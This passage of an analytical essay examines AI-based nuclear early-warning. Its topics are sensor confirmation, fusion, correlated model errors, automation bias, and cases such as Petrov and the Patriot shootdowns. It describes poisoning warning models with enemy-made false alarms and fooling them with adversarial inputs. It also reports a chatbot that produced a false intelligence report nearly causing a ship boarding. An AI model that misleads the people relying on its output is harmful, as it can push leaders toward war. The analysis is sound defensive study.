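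Software that identifies the attacker, which the Defense Innovation Unit has also asked for, could add to the danger. A model that had learned which country usually launches missiles from a region would probably identify that country as the attacker, even if someone else had produced the signal. Leaders could ask the accused government, but they would expect it to deny an attack whether or not it had launched one.

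### Deliberate false alarms

An enemy could also use false alarms to prepare for a real attack. The War on the Rocks article describes how, before the attack on Pearl Harbor, two American privates detected more than 50 aircraft by radar, 137 miles away. They checked the equipment and found no fault, but headquarters told them the aircraft were friendly bombers. Nuño and Standley argue that operators would be even more reluctant to declare an emergency if they had been "burned by false alarms unknowingly contrived by the enemy".

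Crews would be right to become more sceptical for this reason. In a crisis with a 10% prior probability of attack, an alarm from the example's software is about 99% likely to be true. If an enemy could make 1 in 100 harmless events trigger the alarm, without altering the software, that probability would fall to 91%.

Retraining could make matters worse. No warheads arrive after a fake, so engineers would normally label it harmless and add it to the training data. If the enemy then made a real attack resemble the earlier fakes, the software might classify it as harmless. This would be a form of data poisoning that requires no direct access to the training data. Engineers could exclude suspected fakes or label them separately, but only if they recognised them.

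Faking signs of an attack is risky for the enemy too. A convincing fake could provoke a real launch from a country that is prepared to launch on warning, and each fake gives the defenders a recording to study. An enemy would therefore probably use weak signals that trouble the crews but never reach the leaders. A filter is also meant to remove such signals, so crews might not find out that anyone was producing them.

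### Are nuclear warning networks out of reach?

Military warning networks are much harder to reach than commercial websites, and their software is secret. This is a good objection to some of the scenarios above, since an intruder has to get into a data link and anyone altering stored training data has to reach the files.

Secrecy also makes adversarial examples harder to design. Wickramasinghe and colleagues altered their images using full knowledge of the model, which an enemy is unlikely to have. According to NIST, attackers without that knowledge sometimes need fewer than 1,000 test inputs if they can see the model's outputs, but an enemy can't submit inputs to a nuclear warning system and read its scores. An enemy could instead build a substitute model and find inputs that fool it. In research, such inputs often fool the real model too, but an enemy would have no safe way to check.

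However, isolation does not keep everything out. The simulated attack that reached NORAD's live displays in 1979 came from inside the organisation. Nuño and Standley mention malicious code hidden in equipment before it is installed. If software combined many data sources, each one would also be another possible way in.

A sensor has to respond to outside signals to be useful. In the early 1960s, a CIA project called Palladium transmitted false targets into Soviet air defence radars without access to any Soviet network. According to Isegoria's blog post *The CIA learned what the Soviets could and could not see*, Gene Poteat, the engineer in charge, explained that the agency wanted to learn how sensitive the radars were and how proficient their operators were. Imitating a nuclear attack would be much harder, partly because a false radar echo has no hot exhaust for a satellite to detect.

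Hruby and Miller want developers to test nuclear software rigorously against poisoning and spoofing before anyone uses it, and to keep checking it afterwards so that they notice an attack quickly. A country could also have a separate team try to fool its radars with real decoys and transmitters. This would produce real examples of fakes whose labels are certain, and engineers could fix the weaknesses the team found. But if the team failed 300 times, the rule of three would not show that an enemy's chance of success was below 1%. The rule applies only to events that arise in the same way as those in the test, and an enemy might try something the team had not thought of.

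## Confirmation by two independent kinds of sensor

A country that watches for launches with both radars and infrared satellites can catch a signal faked for only one of them. Under the rule of dual phenomenology, analysts treat an attack as confirmed only when two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects both report it. Hart and Goldwater called this a "fundamental and critical design feature" of American warning.

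The rule also appears in a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained it through a freedom of information request, and Hayes (2026) examined it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. The instruction rates infrared and radar coverage separately. Each is green if it covers at least 75% of a threat area and red if it covers less than 25%. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that an American alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems. They presumably mean a formal warning, since a satellite detection alone was enough to start a missile display conference in 1979.

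Two sensors of the same kind provide weaker confirmation. The 2011 instruction calls for two infrared satellites to watch the same area from different angles, which locates a missile more accurately and might expose a glint of sunlight that is visible from only one side. But a large fire could cause false detections on both satellites.

Satellites and radars together can't determine what a missile is carrying. The War on the Rocks article by Nuño and Standley describes pairing infrared satellites instead with sensors that detect nuclear explosions. A characteristic flash at the end of a missile's track would show that the missile was nuclear-armed, but only after the warhead had exploded.

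### How much a second sensor adds

In the base-rate example, an alarm from one sensor in a calm year is true about 1.2% of the time. Suppose the country has both a satellite and a radar system, each with a 99% detection rate and a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, and that their errors are unrelated. Both will flag the same harmless event only once in a million events (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). They will both detect a real attack 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99). The probability that a double alarm is true is then

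P(attack | both alarms) = pD² / (pD² + (1 − p)F²)

With p at 1 in 80,000, pD² is about 0.0000123 and (1 − p)F² is about 0.000001, so the alarm is about 92% likely to be real. Requiring confirmation raises the share of attacks missed from 1% to 2%. An enemy could also prevent confirmation by disabling either system.

This large gain depends on the errors being unrelated. Let c be the share of each sensor's false alarms that come from a cause common to both. The probability that both flag a harmless event becomes

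cF + ((1 − c)F)²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidences. If c is 1 in 100, the first term is 0.00001 and the second is about 0.000001. Double false alarms are then eleven times as common as before, and about nine in ten of them come from shared causes.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Probability that a double alarm is true |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
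| 1 in 1,000 | 86% |
| 1 in 100 | 53% |
| 1 in 10 | 11% |
| All | 1.2% |

Too few false alarms occur to measure c. At 80 ambiguous events a year, each sensor raises a false alarm about once in 12.5 years. To show by the rule of three that c is below 1 in 100, engineers would need 300 false alarms with no shared cause among them, which would take 3,750 years. Waiting for both sensors to raise a false alarm at once would be no quicker. That would happen about once in 1,100 years if c were 1 in 100 and once in 12,500 years if c were zero, so six decades without a double false alarm is consistent with either value.

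The four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 are too few to estimate c precisely. Only one, on the Soviet submarine launches, had a cause that both kinds of sensor could detect, because the missiles were real. If that counts as one shared cause in four, the 95% confidence interval for c is about 0.6% to 81%. Across that interval, the credibility of a double alarm in the example falls from 63% to 1.5%. The count is also debatable, because a second sensor might have corrected the predicted path that caused the alarm.

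Real rocket launches are probably the most important cause of false alarms in both kinds of sensor at once. If a satellite and a radar had both reported the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, each would have correctly detected a launch. Dual phenomenology therefore gives strong protection against faulty sensors, forest fires and false echoes, but much less against a real launch mistaken for an attack.

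### The alerts of June 1980

In June 1980 the check worked because one set of displays showed missiles and another showed none. Satellites and the radars that watched for submarine missiles sent their data directly to all four main command posts. NORAD, one of the four, also analysed the data and sent its results to the other three. Officers at Strategic Air Command could therefore check for a submarine attack on two displays, one based on the direct data and the other on NORAD's results.

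At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, according to Hart and Goldwater, the command's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, and the duty controller sent bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's command centre began to receive reports of submarine missiles. All of these reports came over the circuit from NORAD, not directly from the sensors.

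The staff soon concluded that the data were wrong, but the response continued. The Pacific Command's airborne command post had begun preparing when the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, so it took off even though NORAD's commander had by then confirmed that there was no threat. When engineers reproduced the error at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, crews started their engines again.

The faulty circuit was a chip in a multiplexer, a device that packed NORAD's results into messages for the other posts. It corrupted a message that NORAD sent constantly to check the line and that had the same format as a real attack warning. NORAD had no display of what it was sending.

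The sensors worked throughout, so having a second kind of sensor was not enough to catch this error. It helped that sensor data also reached the command posts by a route that bypassed the chip. If all the data had gone through NORAD's message equipment, that one chip would have been a common cause of false reports from both satellites and radars. This was already partly the case, since the radars that watched for intercontinental missiles reported only to NORAD.

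NORAD then added a display of its outgoing messages and changed the format of the test message. Strategic Air Command had required its duty officer to alert crews on any indication of attack, but now told the officer to compare direct and processed data first under most conditions. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that came just after stray data.

### The Vela flash of 1979

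Nine months before those alerts, on 22 September 1979, Vela 6911, an American satellite for detecting nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash of light from the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. No other kind of sensor clearly confirmed the detection. Wright and De Geer explain in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* that a nuclear fireball in air flashes twice because it is first transparent, then opaque, then transparent again as it expands.

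Two light sensors on the satellite recorded the flash. Both relied on the same physical effect, so neither could confirm the other the way a radar confirms a satellite's detection. Their measurements of the second pulse's brightness also differed.

Searches for other evidence found little. Two other Vela satellites and two missile-warning satellites had not detected a flash, and a search of the warning satellites' infrared data found nothing. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) reports that aircraft found no fallout, seismic records did not help, and apparent fallout in New Zealand rainwater was a false alarm. None of this ruled out an explosion, because the other satellites may have been pointed elsewhere or cloud may have hidden the flash. The Air Force also took several days to send aircraft. *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery* (Cohen and Burr) reports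 that John Deutch, then under secretary of energy, called this "chillingly bad".

Experts drew opposite conclusions from much the same data. In October 1979 a panel of scientists advising the CIA found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion. The physicist Richard Garwin put the odds at two to one in favor of a test, then joined a White House panel that decided a test was unlikely. That panel suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and thrown up debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors. Its main evidence was that the second pulse did not fit the narrow pattern that the two sensors' readings had followed in 12 earlier explosions.

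Wright and De Geer objected that the panel had cut off those 12 records at the point where the sensors normally begin to diverge. A French test in 1974 had produced a similar divergence, though later in the flash. Wright and De Geer concluded that the flash was consistent with a nuclear explosion recorded by an ageing satellite. In a second article, also titled *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, De Geer and Wright (2018) added evidence from radioactive traces and underwater sound. The US Naval Research Laboratory had used underwater sound data to place an explosion near South Africa's Prince Edward Islands.

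Richard Muller, another member of the White House panel, still said in 2019 that the chances of a nuclear explosion were "as close to zero as it gets", according to Space.com's *The Vela Incident*. The CIA once put the probability at more than 90%. The later evidence seems to favour a test, but the dispute has lasted 47 years. Leaders deciding whether to launch on warning would have minutes to settle a similar disagreement about a single sensor.

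### One verdict from many sensors

With dual phenomenology, analysts look at the data from each kind of sensor separately and then compare. Sensor fusion combines the data into a single assessment. If two sensors measure a missile's position with equal and unrelated errors, averaging their readings reduces the typical error by about 30%. Fusion can also pick out a faint heat signal and a faint echo from the same place when neither would be convincing alone. It is fast, and it keeps working if one sensor fails.

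Combining satellite and radar evidence into a single verdict can hide a disagreement between the sensors. Suppose the software scores each sensor's evidence from 0 to 1, weights the satellite score by 0.8 and the radar score by 0.2, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds 0.75. If the satellite scores 1 and the radar scores 0, the total is 0.8 and the alarm sounds, although the radar detected nothing. A rule requiring both sensors to detect an attack would leave this alarm unconfirmed.

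Engineers writing these weights by hand would probably notice the problem. A machine learning model sets its own weights from examples, so if the satellite evidence was always clear in the simulated attacks it trained on, it might learn to give the radar very little weight.

The software may also report too high a probability of attack. In the example, a program that assumes the sensors' errors are unrelated would report 92% after a double alarm, even if shared causes made the true figure 53%. Fusion software is itself a shared source of error, like the chip in June 1980, if operators have no other view of the data.

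This concern arises most directly from Chinese research. China has infrared satellites and large warning radars, so it could apply the two-sensor rule, but Richter and Tom (2026) argue in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, that it probably does not. They cite work on using sensor fusion to make detection faster and more automatic, by researchers connected to a missile test complex at Korla, in Xinjiang. Other researchers affiliated with the Chinese military have used AI to help combine data on a missile's characteristics from several sensors into one output. Richter and Tom worry that operators short of time might rely on a high-confidence fused verdict instead of two separate assessments.

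They also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the writers were mainly concerned about false negatives. That concern would be a reason to dislike the two-sensor rule, which increases the number of missed attacks. Chinese researchers do study false alarms, including their causes in infrared satellites, but they mostly propose technical solutions.

Richter and Tom acknowledge that the evidence is indirect. They write in their summary that China "likely lacks" dual phenomenology safeguards, but in their conclusion that this is difficult to judge with high confidence. They accept that a country can fuse its data and still require two separate confirmations. Rules for using nuclear weapons are unlikely to appear in public engineering papers, so the absence of such a rule there is weak evidence that none exists. The papers are better evidence of what Chinese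 engineers want to build than of what Chinese commanders would require. Richter and Tom also mention a 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper that used past false alarms to argue against automated retaliation.

They list signs that would change their minds, including evidence that fused output is only advisory and not the basis for using nuclear weapons, software that assesses each type of sensor separately, and more discussion by China's leaders of false alarms. They found few of these signs.

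American planners are interested in fusion too. Saltini and colleagues expect AI-driven fusion in American warning systems to reduce false positives and confirm threats faster. Either country could keep most of the benefit by showing the satellite and radar results next to the fused one. Operators would then notice when the software reported high confidence but one sensor had detected nothing.

### Two algorithms instead of one

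Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should adopt a "dual algorithm" approach, with two independent AI systems that use different algorithms and were trained on different data. They suggest it as a safeguard against spoofing and unreliable software. Richter and Tom use the same phrase for models that each receive data from only one type of sensor.

Using two models that read different kinds of sensor is safer than using two that read the same one. If both models read the same satellite data, one may catch the other's mistakes, but a fault in the satellite affects both. If one reads satellite data and the other reads radar data, their errors also have separate physical sources.

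Models tend to make the same mistakes even when their algorithms differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one large set of results, this would have happened about 13% of the time by chance, and every pair of models exceeded that rate. In another set, two related models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, which are the ones a military would want to buy.

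Voting among models doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Averaging has a similar problem. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), averaging forecasts of COVID-19 cases reduced the error by 34%. The reduction would have been 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors unrelated.

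Missile warning models would differ from these, and their errors might be less alike. But neither model could learn from a real attack, so they would still have a strong influence in common. Different teams could write separate simulators, though both teams would probably rely on the same intelligence about the enemy.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 20% of possible attacks are unlike anything simulated, and that each model catches half of those. If either model can raise the alarm and their misses are unrelated, together they catch three-quarters of the unfamiliar attacks. If they miss the same ones, they still catch only half. Nobody can find out which case is closer to the truth without real attacks.

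Engineers can measure shared errors much better on false tracks. They could run both models on 100,000 recorded false tracks, count how often both misclassified the same one, and compare that count with the number expected if their errors were independent. Two models might turn out to be a good safeguard for launch detection.

### Relaxing the rule in a crisis

The two-sensor rule may not apply when tensions are high. Barrett and colleagues, relying largely on Blair's account, write that in normal times NORAD's assessments were high-confidence only if more than one radar system confirmed the satellite's detection. In a crisis, they write, a positive report from one sensor system would be enough for high confidence. It isn't publicly known whether these procedures still apply.

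Russian practice seems to have been similar. Barrett and colleagues cite an account in which radar data could trigger a missile attack signal without satellite confirmation once Russian forces were on high alert, though the criteria might be stricter and the tracking time longer.

Other checks can lapse. In peacetime, the 2011 American instruction requires operators who warn forces overseas of shorter-range missiles to take two separate actions to release a message, but a site commander can reduce this to one in a crisis. This theatre warning system is designed to report quickly, even if that means more false reports. Hayes points out that it shares satellites and ground stations with the strategic system, so a fault in the shared equipment could affect both.

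A country could sensibly relax the rule, because an attacker would probably try to blind or destroy its sensors first, and if it insisted on two reports it might then never confirm a real attack. A single alarm is also more credible when an attack was already likely.

A second sensor makes disagreement about the prior probability of an attack matter much less. An adviser who puts the prior at 1 in 1,000 would think an attack about 99% likely after alarms from two sensors, compared with 50% after one, even if 1 in 100 false alarms had a cause that affected both sensors. Two sensors are therefore most useful in a crisis, provided their errors do not become more common or more likely to occur together.

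In a crisis, NORAD counts a lost sensor as a sign of attack, which would weaken the rule further. A radar that was unexpectedly out of service 1% of the time would confirm a false satellite alarm ten times as often as a radar with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000.

### Waiting for proof

Another way to reduce the risk is to wait for more evidence before retaliating. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) argues for a "decide-under-attack" policy, proposed earlier by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former head of NORAD. After a warning, the president could order a strike but delay it until there was stronger evidence, such as reports from more sensors or confirmation that weapons had landed. The president could cancel the strike if the warning proved false. If the president died or lost communications in a real attack, forces would still carry out the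 order.

The proposal would remove some of the pressure to decide quickly. Barrett and colleagues' best guess is that officers take about 3.5 minutes to resolve a suspicious detection. They estimate that, if a missile came from a submarine, the United States would have about three minutes to decide whether to launch on warning and Russia practically none. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles survived a first strike. If that is right, waiting would be less dangerous than Cold War planners feared.

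Waiting for weapons to land also avoids the validation problem, because an explosion provides ground truth that no test data can. The software would then only need to be good enough to justify steps that leaders can reverse, such as sending bomber crews to their aircraft.

Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might fake an attack across several systems, provoke a delayed order, and then disrupt communications so that the president could not cancel it. They answer that the delay gives officials time to find other ways to communicate, which would still exist because no real attack had taken place. That is probably true of most false alarms, but if a strike goes ahead unless someone cancels it, a communications failure could still cause a war. Requiring a second order to proceed would remove this danger, but an attack that killed the president might then prevent retaliation.

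One explosion might not be conclusive either. It could be a terrorist bomb, which Barrett and colleagues model as a possible cause of a mistaken launch. Leaders who waited for more explosions would be surer of what was happening, but they would lose whatever those explosions destroyed. Waiting is easier for a country with missile submarines hidden at sea than for one with a few missiles at known sites.

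## Operators and their trust in the machine

The usual answer to these problems is to have an officer check the software's output before anyone acts on it, in case the software has misjudged an ambiguous event. How much this helps depends on how people treat a machine's advice.

People can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, leads to errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine gave no alert. People can also dismiss a machine's output despite good reason to believe it, which researchers call algorithm aversion, or the cry-wolf effect when repeated false alarms cause it.

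*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Dismissing alarms can be a reasonable habit. In the base-rate example, 80 of every 81 alarms are false, so a crew that ignored them all would nearly always be right. But if the habit led the crew to dismiss half of the real alarms, they would pass on a warning in only about half of real attacks, even with software that detects 99% of them.

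### What a check is worth

Suppose that an operator who examines an alarm carefully passes on 1 in 10 false alarms and 99% of true ones, and that the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. (Nobody can check the 99%.) Let b be the share of alarms that the operator accepts without really judging them. The rate at which harmless events lead to a warning is then

F × (b + (1 − b) × 0.1)

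where F is the software's false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. The table shows how probable an attack is in a calm year once the operator has passed the alarm on.

| Share of alarms accepted without judgment | Probability that a passed alarm is true |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| 1 in 10 | 6% |
| Half | 2.2% |
| All | 1.2% |

A careful operator makes the alarm about nine times as credible, but automation bias removes more than four-fifths of that gain if the operator defers to the software half the time.

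### Experiments on automation bias

In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on trust in automation. According to Aviation Today (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, and half of them had an automated aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The aid was usually right. When it failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for those with only the instruments. When it recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

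*Automation*, which describes a related experiment, reports that people with an aid did modestly better than people without one when the aid made no error. It attributes the omission errors to the aid rather than to general complacency, because people without an aid did not make the same mistakes on the same events.

Adding a second person or more training may not fix this. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also compared two-person crews with people working alone, and found that they were equally likely to miss events that the automated aid had missed and to follow its wrong advice. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss events. This is a problem for a filter that hides false tracks, because a crew would have to notice a missile that the software had left off the screen.

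A later study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, on identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile. Each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, that was right or wrong at random, and could revise their answer. They changed their answer 23% of the time.

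People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers on its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a little more and 16% for those with the most. People were more likely to switch in the harder rounds and if they had done badly in practice. Switching was not always a mistake, because some of the advice was right.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also young and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful person could work out the answer, the civilians followed wrong advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. Only about half of those rounds contained wrong advice, so when the advice was wrong, the civilians followed it about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%.

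This is fairly encouraging for armies, though the cadets were students in a survey, not officers on watch. They were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing. The gap between the groups persisted after adjusting for practice scores, so skill probably doesn't fully explain it. Still, an operator judging whether a nuclear attack is under way has never practised on a real one, and in that respect is more like the civilians.

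Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably overstates their distrust. The 516 rounds counted for the cadets are close to the number one would expect if every easier round with AI advice were included. Many of the "rejections" may therefore have come from cadets who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer.

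The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly had "extensive testing and training" as when its testing was unfinished, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response is sensible if the tests covered the task. For attack assessment, the tests would cover launches, faults and simulated attacks, so a crew that trusts tested software could end up trusting it to recognize a real attack, even though the tests could not show that it can.

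Good performance can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. If software sorted thousands of tracks correctly, its operators would come to trust it on launches, and they might then also trust it when it reported an attack.

Studies of current AI systems have found similar problems. In January 2026, researchers at Wharton, an American business school, found that people using large language models spend less and less time checking the results, Defense One (2026) reports. They rely on the AI's judgment even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Defense One also quotes a warning that such tools may discourage experienced analysts from using the gut feeling they need to recognise rare exceptions.

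### Stanislav Petrov, 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite reported that the United States had launched a missile. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel and engineer, was the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow. The system soon reported four more launches and, by Petrov's later account, changed its message from a launch to a missile strike. It rated the warning at its highest level of reliability. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with the United States were tense.

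Petrov could not launch anything, but part of his job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was valid, and he told them it was a false alarm. In interviews years later he gave several reasons. He thought an American first strike would surely involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Specialists who watched the satellite's images had not seen a missile. He also described a gut feeling, and put the odds of a real attack at about even.

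Petrov had no radar confirmation, because missiles launched from the United States would not have risen above the radar horizon for some minutes. When nothing had happened about 23 minutes after the alarm, Petrov knew his judgment was right. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had lined up with the satellite's view of an American missile field. Soviet engineers could then change the software, as they could after any launch-detection error.

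This was a good decision, but it rested on assumptions that Petrov could not test. An enemy might have fired a few missiles first to blind the radars or kill the leadership, in which case the small number of missiles would not have meant a false alarm. Believing the odds were even would not normally justify reporting a false alarm, since he could have passed on the warning along with his doubts. His superiors might well have waited for the radars anyway.

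Petrov also distrusted the system because it was new. After ten years of correct reports, he would have had less reason to doubt it. And if the software had shown only a combined verdict, no separate group of specialists would have reported that they saw nothing.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air defence system tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire interceptors by itself or on an operator's command. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews deferred to the system, and it shot down two friendly aircraft.

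On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The system's criteria for that class were broad enough to include a descending aircraft. The battery also received no valid reply from the Tornado's identification equipment, which answers friendly radars with a code. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and no working link to other units that might have corrected the error. They fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April Patriot classified an American Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and interceptors killed its pilot.

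Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a complicated cascade of human and machine failures. An error in an automated aid started it, and an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings made it worse. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance, found that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, even a very small error rate could produce a fatal mistake.

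Engineers wrote the rules that Patriot's software followed and tested it against real missiles and aircraft, so it was much better validated than any software for attack assessment could be. Patriot crews had less time than Petrov, had no independent view of the target, and expected to come under missile attack. A nuclear warning crew in a crisis might face all three conditions at once.

### The Chinese ship

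In 2026 a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. According to a CNN investigation, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, said the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

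Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to help write up this conclusion in the military's usual report format, which seems to have made it look like ordinary, checked intelligence.

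Officials examined the intelligence behind the operation and stopped it when aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board. One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. It also found that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output. Three senators then demanded investigations, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

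People did catch the error, which supports the case for human checks. But they caught it by going back to the original evidence, which they had time to do because a cargo ship is slow. Several people had acted on the report before anyone checked that evidence. In a nuclear alert, officers would have only minutes to examine the equivalent evidence, the raw sensor data.

### Why crews cannot learn how far to trust an alarm

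People learn how far to trust a machine by using it and finding out when it was wrong. A crew that uses software to detect launches can do this because it usually finds out within the hour whether the software was right. Officers may learn, for instance, that the software is reliable in clear weather but poor near sunrise.

Alarms of nuclear attack do not provide such lessons. In the example, about 240 ambiguous events would occur during an officer's three-year posting at a warning centre. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, there is only a 21% chance that the software raises an alarm in that time, and the officer may be off duty when it does. If the software raised alarms more often, the crew would learn that they are false. An enemy could reinforce that belief by deliberately triggering false alarms.

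Officers see plenty of alarms in drills, but there the scenario is usually an attack and the right response is to follow the procedure. Over a career, an officer therefore sees alarms that are "true" in exercises and false on watch. The officer can learn from this to tell an exercise from a normal shift, much as software can learn to recognise a simulator's noise. Instructors could mix false alarms into the drills to give officers useful practice in looking for faults, but the instructors would still be choosing how often the alarms were false and what real attacks looked like.

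Crews might instead judge each alarm by the software's reasons. Petrov could ask what the satellite had detected and whether anyone had seen a missile. A trained model may give a score without any reason that an officer could dispute. A language model can write out its reasons, as the Defense Innovation Unit wants its new software to do, but a plausible explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. Kahn and colleagues note that overly simple or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. They report that the most effective measures get people to check the output independently.

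### What human judgment adds

Officers and the older warning systems have never faced a real nuclear missile attack either, so it seems that anyone who objects to machine learning for that reason should object to people too. Software may even be better than people at the parts of the task that engineers can measure.

The case for human judgment is mostly about false alarms. The objection is correct about the detection rate, since nobody knows what share of real attacks a crew would recognise. If a warning requires both the crew and the software to agree, adding the crew can only lower the share of attacks that lead to a warning.

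A person may make different mistakes from the software, in which case the second judgment removes errors made by the first, as the table above illustrates. The person can also use information that never reached the software, by telephoning a radar station or remembering that an exercise is due. Designers could give software some of this information, but they would have to think of it in advance. For example, only someone who already saw the importance of Norway's plan to launch an unusually large research rocket would have thought to tell the software about it.

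Many people are also reluctant to report a nuclear attack on thin evidence. This reluctance works like a strict threshold for reporting, which engineers could also build into software. It doesn't mean that people perceive the situation better. But engineers must set the software's threshold beforehand, whereas an officer can become more cautious on noticing something odd, or less cautious out of fear, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

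Engineers can measure some of the benefit of having crews check the software. They could ask crews to judge recordings of harmless events without seeing the software's output, then count how often both made the same mistake. If the crews and the software were wrong about the same events, the human check would add little. People and the older machines had a good record in the 999 possible-threat conferences, but that would not show that crews who mostly read a new program's conclusions would do as well.

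### Official commitments to human control

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. General Cotton's promise of a human in the loop repeated the wording of the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, and Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next month, Congress passed a policy statement saying that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. Russia does not seem to have made an equally specific public pledge.

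Nearly 60 states had endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. The declaration urges them to train personnel to understand what their AI systems can and cannot do and to reduce the risk of automation bias. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly called for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, but the United States and Russia voted against the resolution.

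None of these commitments is a binding treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the consensus is encouraging but distracts from AI elsewhere in the system, which may give leaders false confidence in the information they rely on. The Biden–Xi statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warning that prompts it. The American promise also covers informing that decision but doesn't define what the human has to do.

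Suppose that software discards most tracks, combines the rest into a score of 97% and shows that score to an officer, who has one minute to approve a warning and cannot see the sensor data. A government could truthfully say that it had honored its promise to keep a human in the loop and leave the decision to the president, even though the officer has almost no basis for disagreeing with the software.

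A more useful commitment would state what operators can see and do. It could require that they have access to each sensor's data, that software never removes a track before a person can look at it, and that operators record their own judgment before seeing the software's. The last rule would let a commander see whether the operator and the software had agreed independently. It would not prevent automation bias, since people in Horowitz and Kahn's survey also gave an answer first and then changed it 23% of the time. It would also take time. Radar warning alone leaves about eight minutes for everyone involved, and a government that relies on launch on warning may be unwilling to use even one of them for this.

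## Weaker nuclear powers with few sensors

A missile fired between India and Pakistan can land within five minutes, so officers there could not spend eight minutes on an alarm. Countries with so little time also tend to have few sensors and short records. Pakistan, India and North Korea have nothing comparable to the American warning system, and Russia's system is large but has gaps. Governments publish little about their warning systems, so a state may have sensors that are not publicly known.

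### How long a missile takes to arrive

A ballistic missile on its most economical path takes roughly

t = √(2R / g)

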